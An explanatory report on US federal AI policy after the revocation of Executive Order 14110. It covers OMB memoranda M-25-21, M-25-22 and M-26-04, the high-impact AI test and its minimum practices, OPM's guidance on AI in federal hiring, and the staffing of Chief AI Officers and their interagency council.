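# US federal AI governance after the revocation of Executive Order 14110: OMB memoranda M-25-21 and M-25-22, Chief AI Officers and their Council

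## What did revoking Executive Order 14110 undo, and what did it leave in force?

US federal agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks such as detecting fraud, modeling weather patterns and processing grant applications. Congress, the President and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memoranda bind federal agencies, all make rules for that use. In October 2023 President Joe Biden set a government-wide policy on AI in Executive Order 14110. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. On 3 April 2025 OMB replaced the two memoranda it had issued under the order with M-25-21, which governs how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, which governs how they buy it.

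The revocation ended Biden's instructions to the agencies immediately, but OMB's existing memoranda stayed in force for another 73 days. Two statutes also continued to require OMB to issue guidance on AI and agencies to publish lists of their AI uses.

### Orders, statutes and memoranda

An executive order is a President's written directive to the executive branch. A valid order has the force of law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024), but a President can generally amend or repeal any earlier order. Policy made this way can therefore be reversed whenever the presidency changes party. In April 1992, George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton reversed that order ten months later, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked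 George W. Bush's in 2009.

Only Congress, not the President, can repeal a statute. But a statute can also expire if Congress writes an end date into it, as it did in both AI laws relevant here.

An OMB memorandum is an instruction from OMB's director to the heads of agencies. The director can issue one because a statute or an executive order calls for it, or under OMB's general power over federal information technology. A later director can replace it without a vote in Congress. It applies only to agencies. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) points out that the government typically has to write requirements into procurement regulations to bind private contractors.

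A statute normally outlasts an executive order. A memorandum is easy to replace, but it does not automatically lapse when the order that prompted it is revoked. Whether it survives depends on its other sources of support, and by January 2025 OMB's AI memoranda had several.

### The rules that had built up by 2024

Trump himself set the first of these rules in December 2020, near the end of his first term, when he signed Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (White House, 2020). The order required agencies using AI outside defense and national security to follow nine principles: their AI had to be lawful, purposeful, accurate, safe, understandable, traceable, regularly monitored, transparent and accountable.

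The order also started the AI use case inventory, each agency's yearly public list of how it uses or plans to use AI. Trump had the CIO Council, the older statutory council of agency Chief Information Officers, set the format. Each agency had to check its list against the order and, within 120 days, draw up a plan to fix or retire any AI that fell short. Each agency also had to name a responsible official to coordinate the work. The order did not cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, independent regulators, AI research, or AI inside ordinary products such as word processors.

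Later that month Congress passed the AI in Government Act of 2020. Its text sits in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 40—Public Buildings, Property, and Works*. Section 104 gave OMB 270 days to send every agency head a memorandum on AI, which had to:

- inform agencies' policies on acquiring and using AI, including which officials are responsible for what;
- recommend ways to remove barriers to AI while protecting civil liberties, civil rights, and economic and national security;
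- identify best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory effects;
- supply a template for the agencies' own plans.

Each agency then had 180 days to publish either a plan for following the memorandum or a written determination that it did not use AI and did not expect to. OMB must update the memorandum every two years for ten years.

OMB missed the first deadline, September 2021. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) that there was still no government-wide guidance on how agencies should acquire and use AI. A statute can remain in force after a President leaves office, but section 104 contains no penalty for ignoring it.

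The second statute, the Advancing American AI Act, became law in December 2022 as part of the annual defense authorization act. (Press accounts often cite the parent law instead, as Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) does.) The Advancing American AI Act turned the inventory from a presidential requirement into a statutory one. For five years, OMB must require every agency head to keep an inventory of current and planned AI uses, share it with other agencies and publish it, so far as is practicable and lawful. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The Act also gave OMB a year to find a way to ensure that AI contracts follow its guidance, protect privacy and civil rights, and specify who owns and secures the data. OMB had to consider the principles in Trump's 2020 order when writing that guidance.

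Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 was much larger than anything before it. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) counts more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities. Much of the order had no bearing on agencies' own use of AI. The part that drew the most notice required large AI developers and cloud providers to share safety tests and other critical information with the government (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024). Other parts dealt with fields such as health care, education and privacy.

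Section 10 covered the federal government's own use of AI. Biden told OMB to convene an interagency council within 60 days and to issue guidance within 150. The guidance had to require every agency to designate a Chief AI Officer (CAIO) responsible for promoting and governing its use of AI. It also had to set minimum risk practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. The 24 large departments and agencies listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act (the CFO Act agencies) also had to set up internal AI governance boards and write AI strategies. Biden discouraged agencies from imposing blanket bans on generative AI. He left AI in national security systems for a separate memorandum.

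OMB's director at the time, Shalanda Young, signed the guidance, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024, 150 days after Biden signed the order. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) gave agencies 60 days to designate their CAIOs and 180 days to publish compliance plans, and required them to report more in their inventories about risky uses. The order deserves some credit for achieving in five months what the statute had failed to achieve in three years, but OMB published its draft only two days after Biden signed, so the work must have been well under way. A companion memorandum on buying AI, M-24-18, followed later in 2024.

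### From revocation to replacement

On 20 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). It revoked 78 orders and presidential memoranda, including Executive Order 14110, listed as item (ggg). Neither OMB memorandum nor Executive Order 13960 is on the list. Trump told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review the actions agencies had already taken under the revoked orders and take steps to "rescind, replace, or amend such actions as appropriate".

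Three days later, the White House issued an order about AI alone, Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its stated policy is to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance". Section 5(a) required three White House advisers to review everything done under Executive Order 14110 and identify any actions that might conflict with that policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". If they could not do so immediately, they had to grant any exemptions the existing rules allowed in the meantime. Section 5(b) gave OMB 60 days to revise memoranda M-24-10 and M-24-18 "as necessary" to fit the new policy.

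Executive Order 14148 revoked Executive Order 14110, though people often credit the later Executive Order 14179. Trump did so himself in a December 2025 order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), writing that he had revoked his predecessor's policy "pursuant to" Executive Order 14179. But the January text of Executive Order 14179 already refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", and the White House named Executive Order 14148 as the instrument in a letter of 17 March 2025 to the Speaker of the House.

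The 60-day deadline passed on 24 March, and the new memoranda are dated 3 April, ten days late. (Brookings dates them 15 April, but M-25-21 itself bears the 3 April date, which also appears in the law firm Akin's summary, *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025).) M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), signed by OMB's new director, Russell Vought, "rescinds and replaces" M-24-10. M-25-22 did the same for the earlier memorandum on buying AI.

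### Why the memoranda outlived the order

The wording of the two January orders is the clearest evidence that M-24-10 and M-24-18 remained in force until April. The orders called for a White House review, OMB revisions and interim exemptions for agencies, none of which would have been needed if revoking Executive Order 14110 had cancelled everything done under it. Brookings read it the same way in May 2025, saying that the repeal nullified Biden's order but did not address the agency actions taken under it.

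More fundamentally, OMB had never relied on the order alone. Young's memorandum cited both statutes before the order. When a commenter on the draft questioned whether OMB had statutory authority to make agencies stop using AI that broke the risk rules, OMB replied in its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) that the AI in Government Act supported the requirement, as did a clause of the Advancing American AI Act that lets the director address "any other issue or concern" relevant to appropriate use. Both statutes were backed by OMB's long-standing power, under title 44 of the U.S. Code, to set binding policy on information technology.

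Young noted that Executive Orders 13960 and 14110 both excluded independent regulatory agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, from their definition of an agency, while the two Acts include them. M-24-10 therefore applied to these agencies through the statutes, and the revocation changed none of their obligations because Executive Order 14110 had never bound them.

The footnotes in Vought's M-25-21 show that much of the legal basis remained in force. Footnote 3 lists the laws and policies behind the memorandum's requirements: the AI in Government Act, the Advancing American AI Act, Executive Order 13960 and Executive Order 14179. Footnote 4 repeats a passage of Young's memorandum almost word for word, without the mention of Executive Order 14110, and describes the AI in Government Act as the law "which required the issuance of this memorandum". The new administration therefore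 accepted in writing that it had to have a memorandum of this kind. Footnote 20 cites section 7225 of the Advancing American AI Act as the source of the inventory duty.

The statutes specify some of what the memorandum had to contain, but they do not include many of the familiar governance arrangements.

| Duty | Does a statute require it? | Basis in 2024 | Basis in M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum on agencies' use of AI | Yes, AI in Government Act | Both Acts and Executive Order 14110 | Both Acts and Executive Orders 13960 and 14179 |
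| Agency compliance plans | Yes, AI in Government Act | The same Act | The same Act |
| AI use case inventories | Yes, Advancing American AI Act | The same Act and Executive Orders 13960 and 14110 | The same Act and Executive Order 13960 |
| Chief AI Officers | No | Executive Order 14110 | Executive Orders 13960 and 14179 |
| AI governance boards at CFO Act agencies | No | Executive Order 14110 | Executive Orders 13960 and 14179 |
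| Interagency council of CAIOs | No | Executive Order 14110 | OMB's own instruction |
| Minimum risk practices | Not in so many words | Executive Order 14110 and OMB's reading of both Acts | Both Acts and Executive Orders 13960 and 14179 |

The revocation did affect the officers, the boards and the council. Neither Act mentions a Chief AI Officer. The closest provision requires OMB's memorandum to identify the responsibilities of officials who manage AI. After 20 January the CAIOs held their posts under a memorandum whose stated reason for having them, "as required by Executive Order 14110", no longer applied. OMB's general power over information technology was probably enough to keep the posts in place, but no statute would have stopped Vought from abolishing them, the boards or the council. Keeping all three was his policy choice. OMB did not have the same choice about the compliance plans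 and the inventories.

One of the CAIOs' duties did lose its basis that day. M-24-10 had made them responsible for carrying out a section of Executive Order 14091, Biden's 2023 order on racial equity, which Trump revoked in the same list. But many of the instructions in section 10 of Executive Order 14110 were one-time tasks with deadlines in 2023 or 2024. OMB had already convened the council and written the guidance, and the revocation did not undo that work.

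Federal AI statutes were still in use a year after the revocation. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 94 government-wide AI requirements in September 2025, drawn from laws, executive orders and guidance. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) based the duty to report 2025 inventories on the Advancing American AI Act, Executive Order 13960 and M-25-21.

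The first of those three is temporary. The Act's provisions on AI contracts, including the "any other issue or concern" clause that OMB used to defend its risk rules, expire on 23 December 2027. The five-year inventory duty ends by about February 2028. Unless Congress extends that duty, the inventories will then rest on an executive order and an OMB memorandum, which a President or an OMB director can withdraw.

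## What did the April 2025 memoranda keep, and what did they change?

OMB kept the basic method of M-24-10. Agencies must still identify the AI uses that could do serious harm, apply minimum safeguards to them, and stop any use that doesn't comply. But M-25-21 has a narrower test for which uses need safeguards, and it drops several protections for people affected by AI decisions.

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
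|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Advance AI while managing risks, especially to rights and safety | Accelerate AI use while keeping public trust |
| Risk categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | High-impact |
| When the presumption covers a listed use | AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | AI is a principal basis for the decision or action |
| Who can take a listed use out | Only the CAIO, after a risk assessment | An "appropriate agency official", by written notice to the CAIO |
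| Minimum practices | Nine, plus six more for rights-impacting AI | Seven |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| Extensions | Up to one year, from OMB | None |
| Waivers | By the CAIO, with a public summary | The same |
| Public notice | To people who interact with the AI, and to those it harms | No such duty |
| Opt-out | A human alternative, where practicable, for rights-impacting AI | Only in pilots, when possible |
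| Discrimination testing | Compare performance across demographic groups | No set test, but agencies must plan and monitor for unlawful discrimination |

### From two risk categories to one

M-24-10 had defined two kinds of risky AI. AI was rights-impacting if its output was a principal basis for a decision about a specific person or entity that seriously affected civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. It was safety-impacting if it could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Some uses, such as medical diagnosis, were listed under both.

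Vought merged the two into high-impact AI, whose output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs;
- access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
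- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets or resources, including sensitive or classified information.

The environment is no longer on the list. The new definition is broader in one respect, because the decision no longer has to concern a specific person or entity. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that agencies would probably find the new definition significantly easier to apply, because it requires one determination instead of two.

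M-25-21 contains no definition of "principal basis", although most hard cases turn on it. Vought gives two clues. A footnote explains that AI can form part of a decision process in a high-impact field without its output being a principal basis for the decision. The main text adds that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees it. An agency therefore cannot escape the rules simply by having an employee approve what the AI produces. (M-25-22 paraphrases the test as "the primary basis", which would be narrower still, since a decision can have several principal bases but only one primary one.)

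### The presumed categories

Section 6 of M-25-21 lists 15 categories of AI presumed to be high-impact, including patient diagnosis, identification of criminal suspects, immigration risk assessments, benefits eligibility, and federal hiring. Young's longer lists also included voting infrastructure, industrial emissions, emotion detection, student monitoring, and copying a person's voice or likeness without consent. Agencies must still check these additional uses against the general definition of high-impact AI, but they no longer presume that the uses meet it.

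The change in the presumption's wording matters more than the missing items. M-24-10 applied the presumption to AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity, while M-25-21 applies it only to AI that is already a principal basis for the decision. Suppose a caseworker investigating benefit fraud considers an AI risk score along with bank records and an interview. If the score significantly influenced the result, the old presumption applied. Under the new wording, the agency can argue that it does not apply.

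The underlying definition of rights-impacting AI also used "principal basis", so an agency could have reached the same result in 2024, but the process was harder. Only the CAIO could lift the presumption, and only after documenting a risk assessment specific to the system and its context. The CAIO then had to tell OMB within 30 days. Now another official can make the determination and notify the CAIO in writing. The CAIO can reverse the determination and must give it to OMB on request. (A table at the end of M-25-21 lists a duty to report these determinations to OMB, but the paragraph it cites covers only waivers.) Agencies must still publish a summary of each determination.

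### The seven minimum practices

For each high-impact use, Vought requires agencies to:

1. **Test the AI before deployment** and plan how to reduce its risks. An agency that cannot see the vendor's code or data can query the service and study its outputs.
2. **Complete an impact assessment** covering the AI's purpose, expected benefits, data, costs, and effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer from the agency who did not help develop the AI must comment on it, and an official must sign to accept the risk.
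3. **Monitor the AI in use**, with periodic human review, for poor performance and harm.
4. **Train its operators** to interpret its output and act on it.
5. **Provide human oversight**, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. **Offer a timely human review and an appeal**, "when appropriate", to people affected by AI-enabled decisions.
7. **Take feedback from users and the public**, "where appropriate".

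The number of required practices fell from 15 to seven, but the requirements were cut by less than that suggests. M-25-21 folded the old independent evaluation into the impact assessment and combined several monitoring duties. It also extended the requirements for appeals and public feedback, which previously applied only to rights-impacting AI, to uses that affect safety.

M-25-21 dropped some of the protections Young had required. It does not require agencies to tell people when they are dealing with a service that relies on AI and is likely to affect them, to notify them when AI contributes to an adverse decision, such as a denial of benefits, or to let them choose a human alternative where practicable. It keeps the right of appeal, but that right is less useful to people who do not know that AI played a part in the decision.

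Agencies also no longer have to measure whether a system performs worse for some demographic groups than for others. They must still describe any planned measures against unlawful discrimination in the impact assessment, and monitor systems for breaches of civil rights law. IAPP's report that the new memoranda lack an emphasis on algorithmic bias is therefore mostly, but not entirely, right.

Young had also told agencies not to use AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks. Vought sets no such threshold, but requires agencies to document benefits and risks and to stop using high-impact AI if they cannot properly mitigate the risks.

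### Pilots, waivers and the 2026 deadline

M-25-21 exempts pilot programs from the seven practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the CAIO certifies and centrally tracks them. Agencies must still let participants opt in or out when possible, and apply the practices where practicable. The memorandum sets no maximum number of people or months, so the exemption depends heavily on the CAIO's judgment. The earlier M-24-10 encouraged pilots as a final stage of testing, but exempted only AI used solely to evaluate a possible purchase or to carry out the required tests.

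A CAIO can also waive one or more practices for a particular use if following them would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to ...". The CAIO must put the reasons in writing, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary. No one else can grant a waiver. Almost all of this comes from M-24-10, including the public disclosure of waivers, although Brookings described that requirement as new.

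M-25-21 tells agencies to let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" assess and accept the risks of AI uses, and encourages them to choose officials who answer for the program's results. These officials are likely to understand the work, but they also have the most to gain from going ahead. The main check on them is an independent reviewer, and that check is weaker than it was under M-24-10. The reviewer used to have to ensure that the system worked as intended and that its benefits outweighed its risks, but now identifies concerns and passes them to the official who decides whether to accept the risk.

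Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were following the practices, and they must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply. Young's deadline for the same step was 1 December 2024, 16 months earlier. Her rules let OMB grant extensions of up to a year. Vought's do not provide for extensions, so waivers are the formal way to keep using AI that does not meet every practice.

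### What the rules do not cover

M-25-21, like M-24-10, does not apply to AI used as part of a national security system. It also excludes most research and any software that only follows rules written by humans. The intelligence agencies are exempt from the risk practices even for AI outside national security systems, but the Defense Department is not.

Trump dealt with national security systems separately in a June 2026 presidential memorandum, NSPM-11. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it directs the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, make sure the systems they field are robust and controllable, and preserve clear lines of accountability. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, criticized the memorandum in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), writing that it "pays lip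 service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

### An example: AI in federal hiring

On 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies on how to apply the high-impact test to recruitment. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, by OPM's director, Kupor (2026), describes four kinds of AI use as generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements and related material, helping to evaluate applicants, checking files before a job offer, and analyzing completed hiring in aggregate.

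The second is the most contentious. Suppose an agency uses AI to check résumés against a job's minimum qualifications. Section 6 lists "pre-employment screening", and a rejection plainly has a significant effect on an applicant's access to employment. Whether the use is high-impact then depends on whether the AI's output is a principal basis for the rejection.

For Kupor, the answer depends on what justifies the decision. If the AI finds and summarizes the relevant parts of an application, and an official reviews the whole application and decides on that evidence, the summary is generally not a principal basis. If officials ratify the AI's conclusions, those conclusions are a principal basis, and the seven practices apply. The same is true of AI scores that the certifying official cannot trace to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers. Two agencies could therefore use the same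 software and correctly differ on whether their use is high-impact. An agency that decides its use is not high-impact must document the reasons and notify its CAIO.

OPM issued the advice because it thought agencies were being too careful. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, its chief information officer, Starr, wrote that agencies too often treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but told FedScoop (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026) that a tool can greatly affect an outcome and still fall outside the safeguards.

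Kupor's reading fits the text of M-25-21, including the footnote on decision processes, but it raises a practical problem. A summary saves little time if an official still reads every application in full, and if the official relies on the summary instead, the use may become high-impact without anybody noticing. Kupor partly addresses this by requiring agencies to check the AI's accuracy through sampling, with particular attention to rejections. Under M-24-10 the summary would probably have triggered the presumption anyway, because it would significantly influence who got through.

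Other hiring law still applies, including veterans' preference and accessibility rules. But OPM has removed references to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which gave guidance on discrimination, from its regulations. The Justice Department had found the guidelines unlawful in an opinion of 9 June 2026. It objected that they encouraged race-conscious decisions through "disparate impact" liability, under which an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately harms one group, even if the harm is unintended. However, Kupor lists checking aggregate hiring data for adverse impact among the acceptable uses of AI.

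The advice is OPM's own view, which it developed in consultation with OMB. Where the two conflict, M-25-21 prevails.

### Buying AI under M-25-22

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) set the rules for contracts. They apply to solicitations issued from 30 September 2025, 180 days after the memorandum, and to existing contracts that agencies renew or extend after that date. They do not cover national security systems, purchases by the intelligence agencies, AI that a contractor happens to use while doing other work, or common commercial products that contain some AI. A word processor that corrects grammar would probably be exempt unless an agency bought it mainly for its AI.

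Agencies must set out who owns which data. Their procedures should ensure that contracts permanently bar vendors from using non-public agency data, or the AI's outputs, to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. Young had already asked agencies to consider such clauses in M-24-10, though Brookings presented the ban as a departure from the Biden-era rules on buying AI.

Vendor lock-in occurs when changing supplier becomes too expensive or difficult. To prevent it, Vought requires contract terms on matters such as moving data and models to a new supplier, rights to code written under the contract, and transparent pricing. Contracts must also let agencies test the AI regularly, using data that the vendor cannot see, and must ensure compliance with the seven practices for high-impact uses. Where practicable, agencies must tell bidders in advance if a high-impact use is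 likely.

Agencies must also "maximize the use" of AI developed and produced in the United States, as far as the law allows. M-25-22 does not define American AI or give it a price preference, so it is hard to see how an agency could fail this requirement.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's shared purchasing, had 100 days to plan public buying guides and 200 days to build an online library of contract language and other resources for agencies. GSA later wrote its own AI terms. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reported that they would take effect on 19 October 2026, with changes that some industry groups had requested.

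### "Unbiased AI" and M-26-04

OMB added more contract rules on 11 December 2025 to implement Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which Trump had signed in July. The order set two principles for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

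Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, turned the order into contract requirements. When an agency seeks to buy a language model, it must ask the vendor for:

- the acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes matters such as training, known risks and test results;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

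An agency can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests or the vendor's standing instructions to the model. Where practicable, it should not demand sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

Agencies should make the requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. They should also amend existing contracts where practicable, and do so before extending them.

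M-25-21's duties for high-impact AI depend on how an agency uses a system, whereas M-26-04 covers every language model an agency buys, even one that only summarizes cybersecurity reports. M-26-04 sets no test score or other measure of neutrality, and agencies have to judge neutrality mostly from documents that vendors supply.

### A fundamental shift, or more of the same?

According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the April memoranda "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction from the prior Administration". In the accompanying announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". But Brookings found the continuity "more striking than the change", and a reporter for IAPP wrote that the new guidance shared "the same DNA" as Biden's. Dennis Hirsch, a law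 professor at Ohio State University, told IAPP that there was more overlap than he had expected but that some important things were missing.

Brookings is right about structure, since the test, the list of presumed uses, the waiver and the duty to stop are all recognizable from 2024. The text also gives limited support to the complaint about bureaucracy, because OMB barely changed the waiver process and added a cost analysis and a signature to each impact assessment. The White House has a better case that the purpose changed, since Vought tells agencies to treat governance as a way of speeding up adoption.

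But the continuity reading understates the importance of the narrower presumption and the loss of notice, opt-outs and disparity testing. These changes matter much more to people harmed by AI-assisted decisions than to officials running AI programs, for whom M-25-21 is a revision of M-24-10.

OMB does not appear to have amended either April memorandum since. M-26-04 complements M-25-22 without replacing it, and Kupor treated M-25-21 as the controlling policy in August 2026. The AI in Government Act sets a two-year update cycle, so the next update of M-25-21 would be due by April 2027, counting from April 2025. M-26-04 will expire on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it.

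## What became of the Chief AI Officers, their Council and the CIO Council?

Agencies still have Chief AI Officers (CAIOs) and a Council for them. But by October 2026, a trade-press roster listed a non-acting CAIO at only eight of the 24 CFO Act agencies. The Council's chair, Greg Barbaccia, left government on 31 August 2026, and OMB does not appear to have announced a successor. The older CIO Council is more secure because Congress created it by statute.

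### The officers and their boards

Section 3 of M-25-21 required every agency to keep its CAIO or designate a new one within 60 days. At a CFO Act agency, the CAIO must belong to the Senior Executive Service, the government's corps of top managers, or hold an equivalent rank. At other agencies, the minimum is GS-14, the second-highest grade on the main federal pay scale. Vought also wanted CAIOs to be senior enough to deal regularly with the deputy secretary.

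Much of a CAIO's job is promoting AI. CAIOs advise the agency head on AI, recommend investments, help prepare the workforce, represent the agency on outside councils and make sure that it shares its custom-developed AI code. They also maintain the AI use case inventory. They are responsible for controlling high-impact AI, which involves setting up processes to decide which uses qualify, measure their performance and have them independently reviewed, as well as overseeing compliance and deciding on waivers.

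One official therefore has to both promote AI and police its use. An agency head can give the job to an existing official, such as the Chief Information Officer (CIO), the Chief Data Officer or the Chief Technology Officer, as long as that person has "significant expertise in AI". There are good reasons to do this, since a CIO already controls budgets and systems, while a new CAIO with no staff may struggle to get anyone's attention. But it can add to the conflict, because a CIO who is also the CAIO oversees the safeguards on systems that the CIO's own office may have bought or built.

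Each CFO Act agency must also have an AI governance board, which can be an existing body. The deputy secretary or an equivalent official chairs it, and the CAIO is vice-chair. It must include the offices responsible for technology, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, law, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The privacy and civil rights offices can use the board to object to a project, but section 3 does not give them a veto or require the board to approve individual high-impact uses.

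### Who held the post in October 2026?

GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, last updated on 19 October 2026, lists AI leaders across the government. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.) Sorting its entries for the 24 CFO Act agencies gives the following count:

| Status of the CAIO | Number | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Named, not acting | 8 | Agriculture, Commerce, Defense, Education, Labor, Treasury, Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), GSA |
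| Named, acting | 6 | Health and Human Services, State, Transportation, Veterans Affairs, NASA, National Science Foundation |
| Named, but sources conflict | 2 | Interior, OPM |
| Unknown | 5 | Energy, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, Justice, Social Security Administration |
| Not on the roster | 3 | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration, U.S. Agency for International Development |

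At least ten of the 14 officials in the first two rows combined the AI role with another senior role. Three were also CIOs, at Commerce, Labor and Health and Human Services. Four were also responsible for data, two were also Chief Technology Officers, and the Defense Department combines the chief digital and AI officer roles in one post. Treasury has the clearest example of a CAIO with no other listed job.

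An agency whose CAIO is listed as "unknown" may still have one, because GovCIO Media relied on agency websites, compliance plans and LinkedIn profiles, any of which can be out of date. Interior's compliance plan, for example, names a CAIO whose LinkedIn profile has shown a different title since February 2026. Agencies must notify OMB within 30 days when a CAIO changes or the post falls vacant, so OMB should know how many posts are vacant, but section 3 does not require anyone to tell the public.

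Some of the gaps probably result from combining the two posts. Antoine McCord was both CIO and CAIO at Homeland Security until August 2026, and Eric Sidle held both jobs at Housing and Urban Development before moving to Interior. Both departments have since had a new or acting CIO, but it is unclear whether either official also took over the CAIO role. Other gaps are older. The Justice Department's first CAIO, Jonathan Mayer, left in early 2025, and the roster names no successor. At State, Amy Ritualo had been acting CAIO for 21 months.

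Turnover among chief AI officers (CAIOs) has been high for such a new post. OMB has only required agencies to designate them since 2024, yet Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* followed the careers of 27 who had already left. It found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers.

Acting officials can do everything that M-25-21 requires of a CAIO. However, the memorandum leaves much to the CAIO's judgment, including which pilots can skip the safeguards and whether to overrule a colleague who decides a system is not high-impact. An official who expects to leave the post within months, or who has a second department-wide job, is probably less likely to challenge colleagues on these decisions.

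### The CAIO Council

In M-25-21, Vought gave OMB 90 days, until early July 2025, to reconvene the Council it had convened under Biden's order. The Council's members are the CAIOs of the CFO Act agencies, representatives of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and anyone else the chair adds. OMB's director, or a senior OMB official the director designates, chairs the Council.

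The Council coordinates how agencies develop and use AI, other than in national security systems. It is supposed to help them comply with M-25-21 and produce shared templates, technical resources and examples of good practice. Section 3 does not give the Council power to approve an agency's AI, order the agency to stop using it or review a waiver. The Council will end on 3 April 2030 unless OMB's director extends it.

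On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of policies to speed up AI development and use. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, the plan called for formalizing the Council as "the primary venue for interagency coordination and collaboration on AI adoption". M-25-21 had already named the Council as the primary body for coordinating AI across agencies, so the plan's main addition was a list of six other councils for the Council to work with, including those for CIOs, data officers, personnel chiefs and privacy officials.

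The plan also gave OMB several projects that need this kind of coordination:

- a talent exchange that quickly lends AI specialists to agencies that need them;
- a purchasing "toolbox", run by GSA, from which any agency could choose among several models;
- a program for passing advanced AI tools from one agency to another;
- access to frontier language models, with training, for all employees whose work could benefit.

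There is little public record of what the Council has done. The CAIO Council's *About CAIOC* page describes its purpose and membership, and its *Leadership & Members* page lists 21 agencies, but neither page mentions a meeting, a decision or a finished template. The 21 do not include the Social Security Administration or the Small Business Administration, although M-25-21 makes the CAIOs of both agencies members. Section 3 does not require the Council to publish minutes, so it may well have done useful work in private, but nobody outside the government can easily check. In June 2026, a Brookings study still described the Council as "in the early stages of organization".

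### How the CIO Council differs

Congress established the CIO Council in the E-Government Act of 2002. The current statute, 44 U.S.C. § 3603, names the council's members, including the CIOs of the CFO Act agencies, and makes it the principal interagency forum for improving how agencies buy, build, share and use information technology. The council has no end date, and only Congress can abolish it, whereas OMB's director could abolish the CAIO Council with a new memorandum or let it lapse in 2030.

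The two councils have had the same leader. By statute, OMB's deputy director for management chairs the CIO Council, and the Federal CIO runs its work on the deputy director's behalf. According to *About CAIOC*, the Federal CIO also chairs the CAIO Council, but the *Leadership & Members* page lists the Federal Chief AI Officer as chair. The discrepancy made no practical difference while Barbaccia held both positions.

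Formally, the CIO Council handles information technology in general, and the CAIO Council handles the use of AI in agencies' programs. If an agency wanted to buy a chatbot for its benefits caseworkers, the CIO would decide whether the system is secure enough to connect to the agency's network, and the CAIO would decide whether it is high-impact and whether the agency has tested it properly. M-25-21 states in a footnote that accepting the risks of an AI use is separate from authorizing the information system it runs on, and does not replace that authorization.

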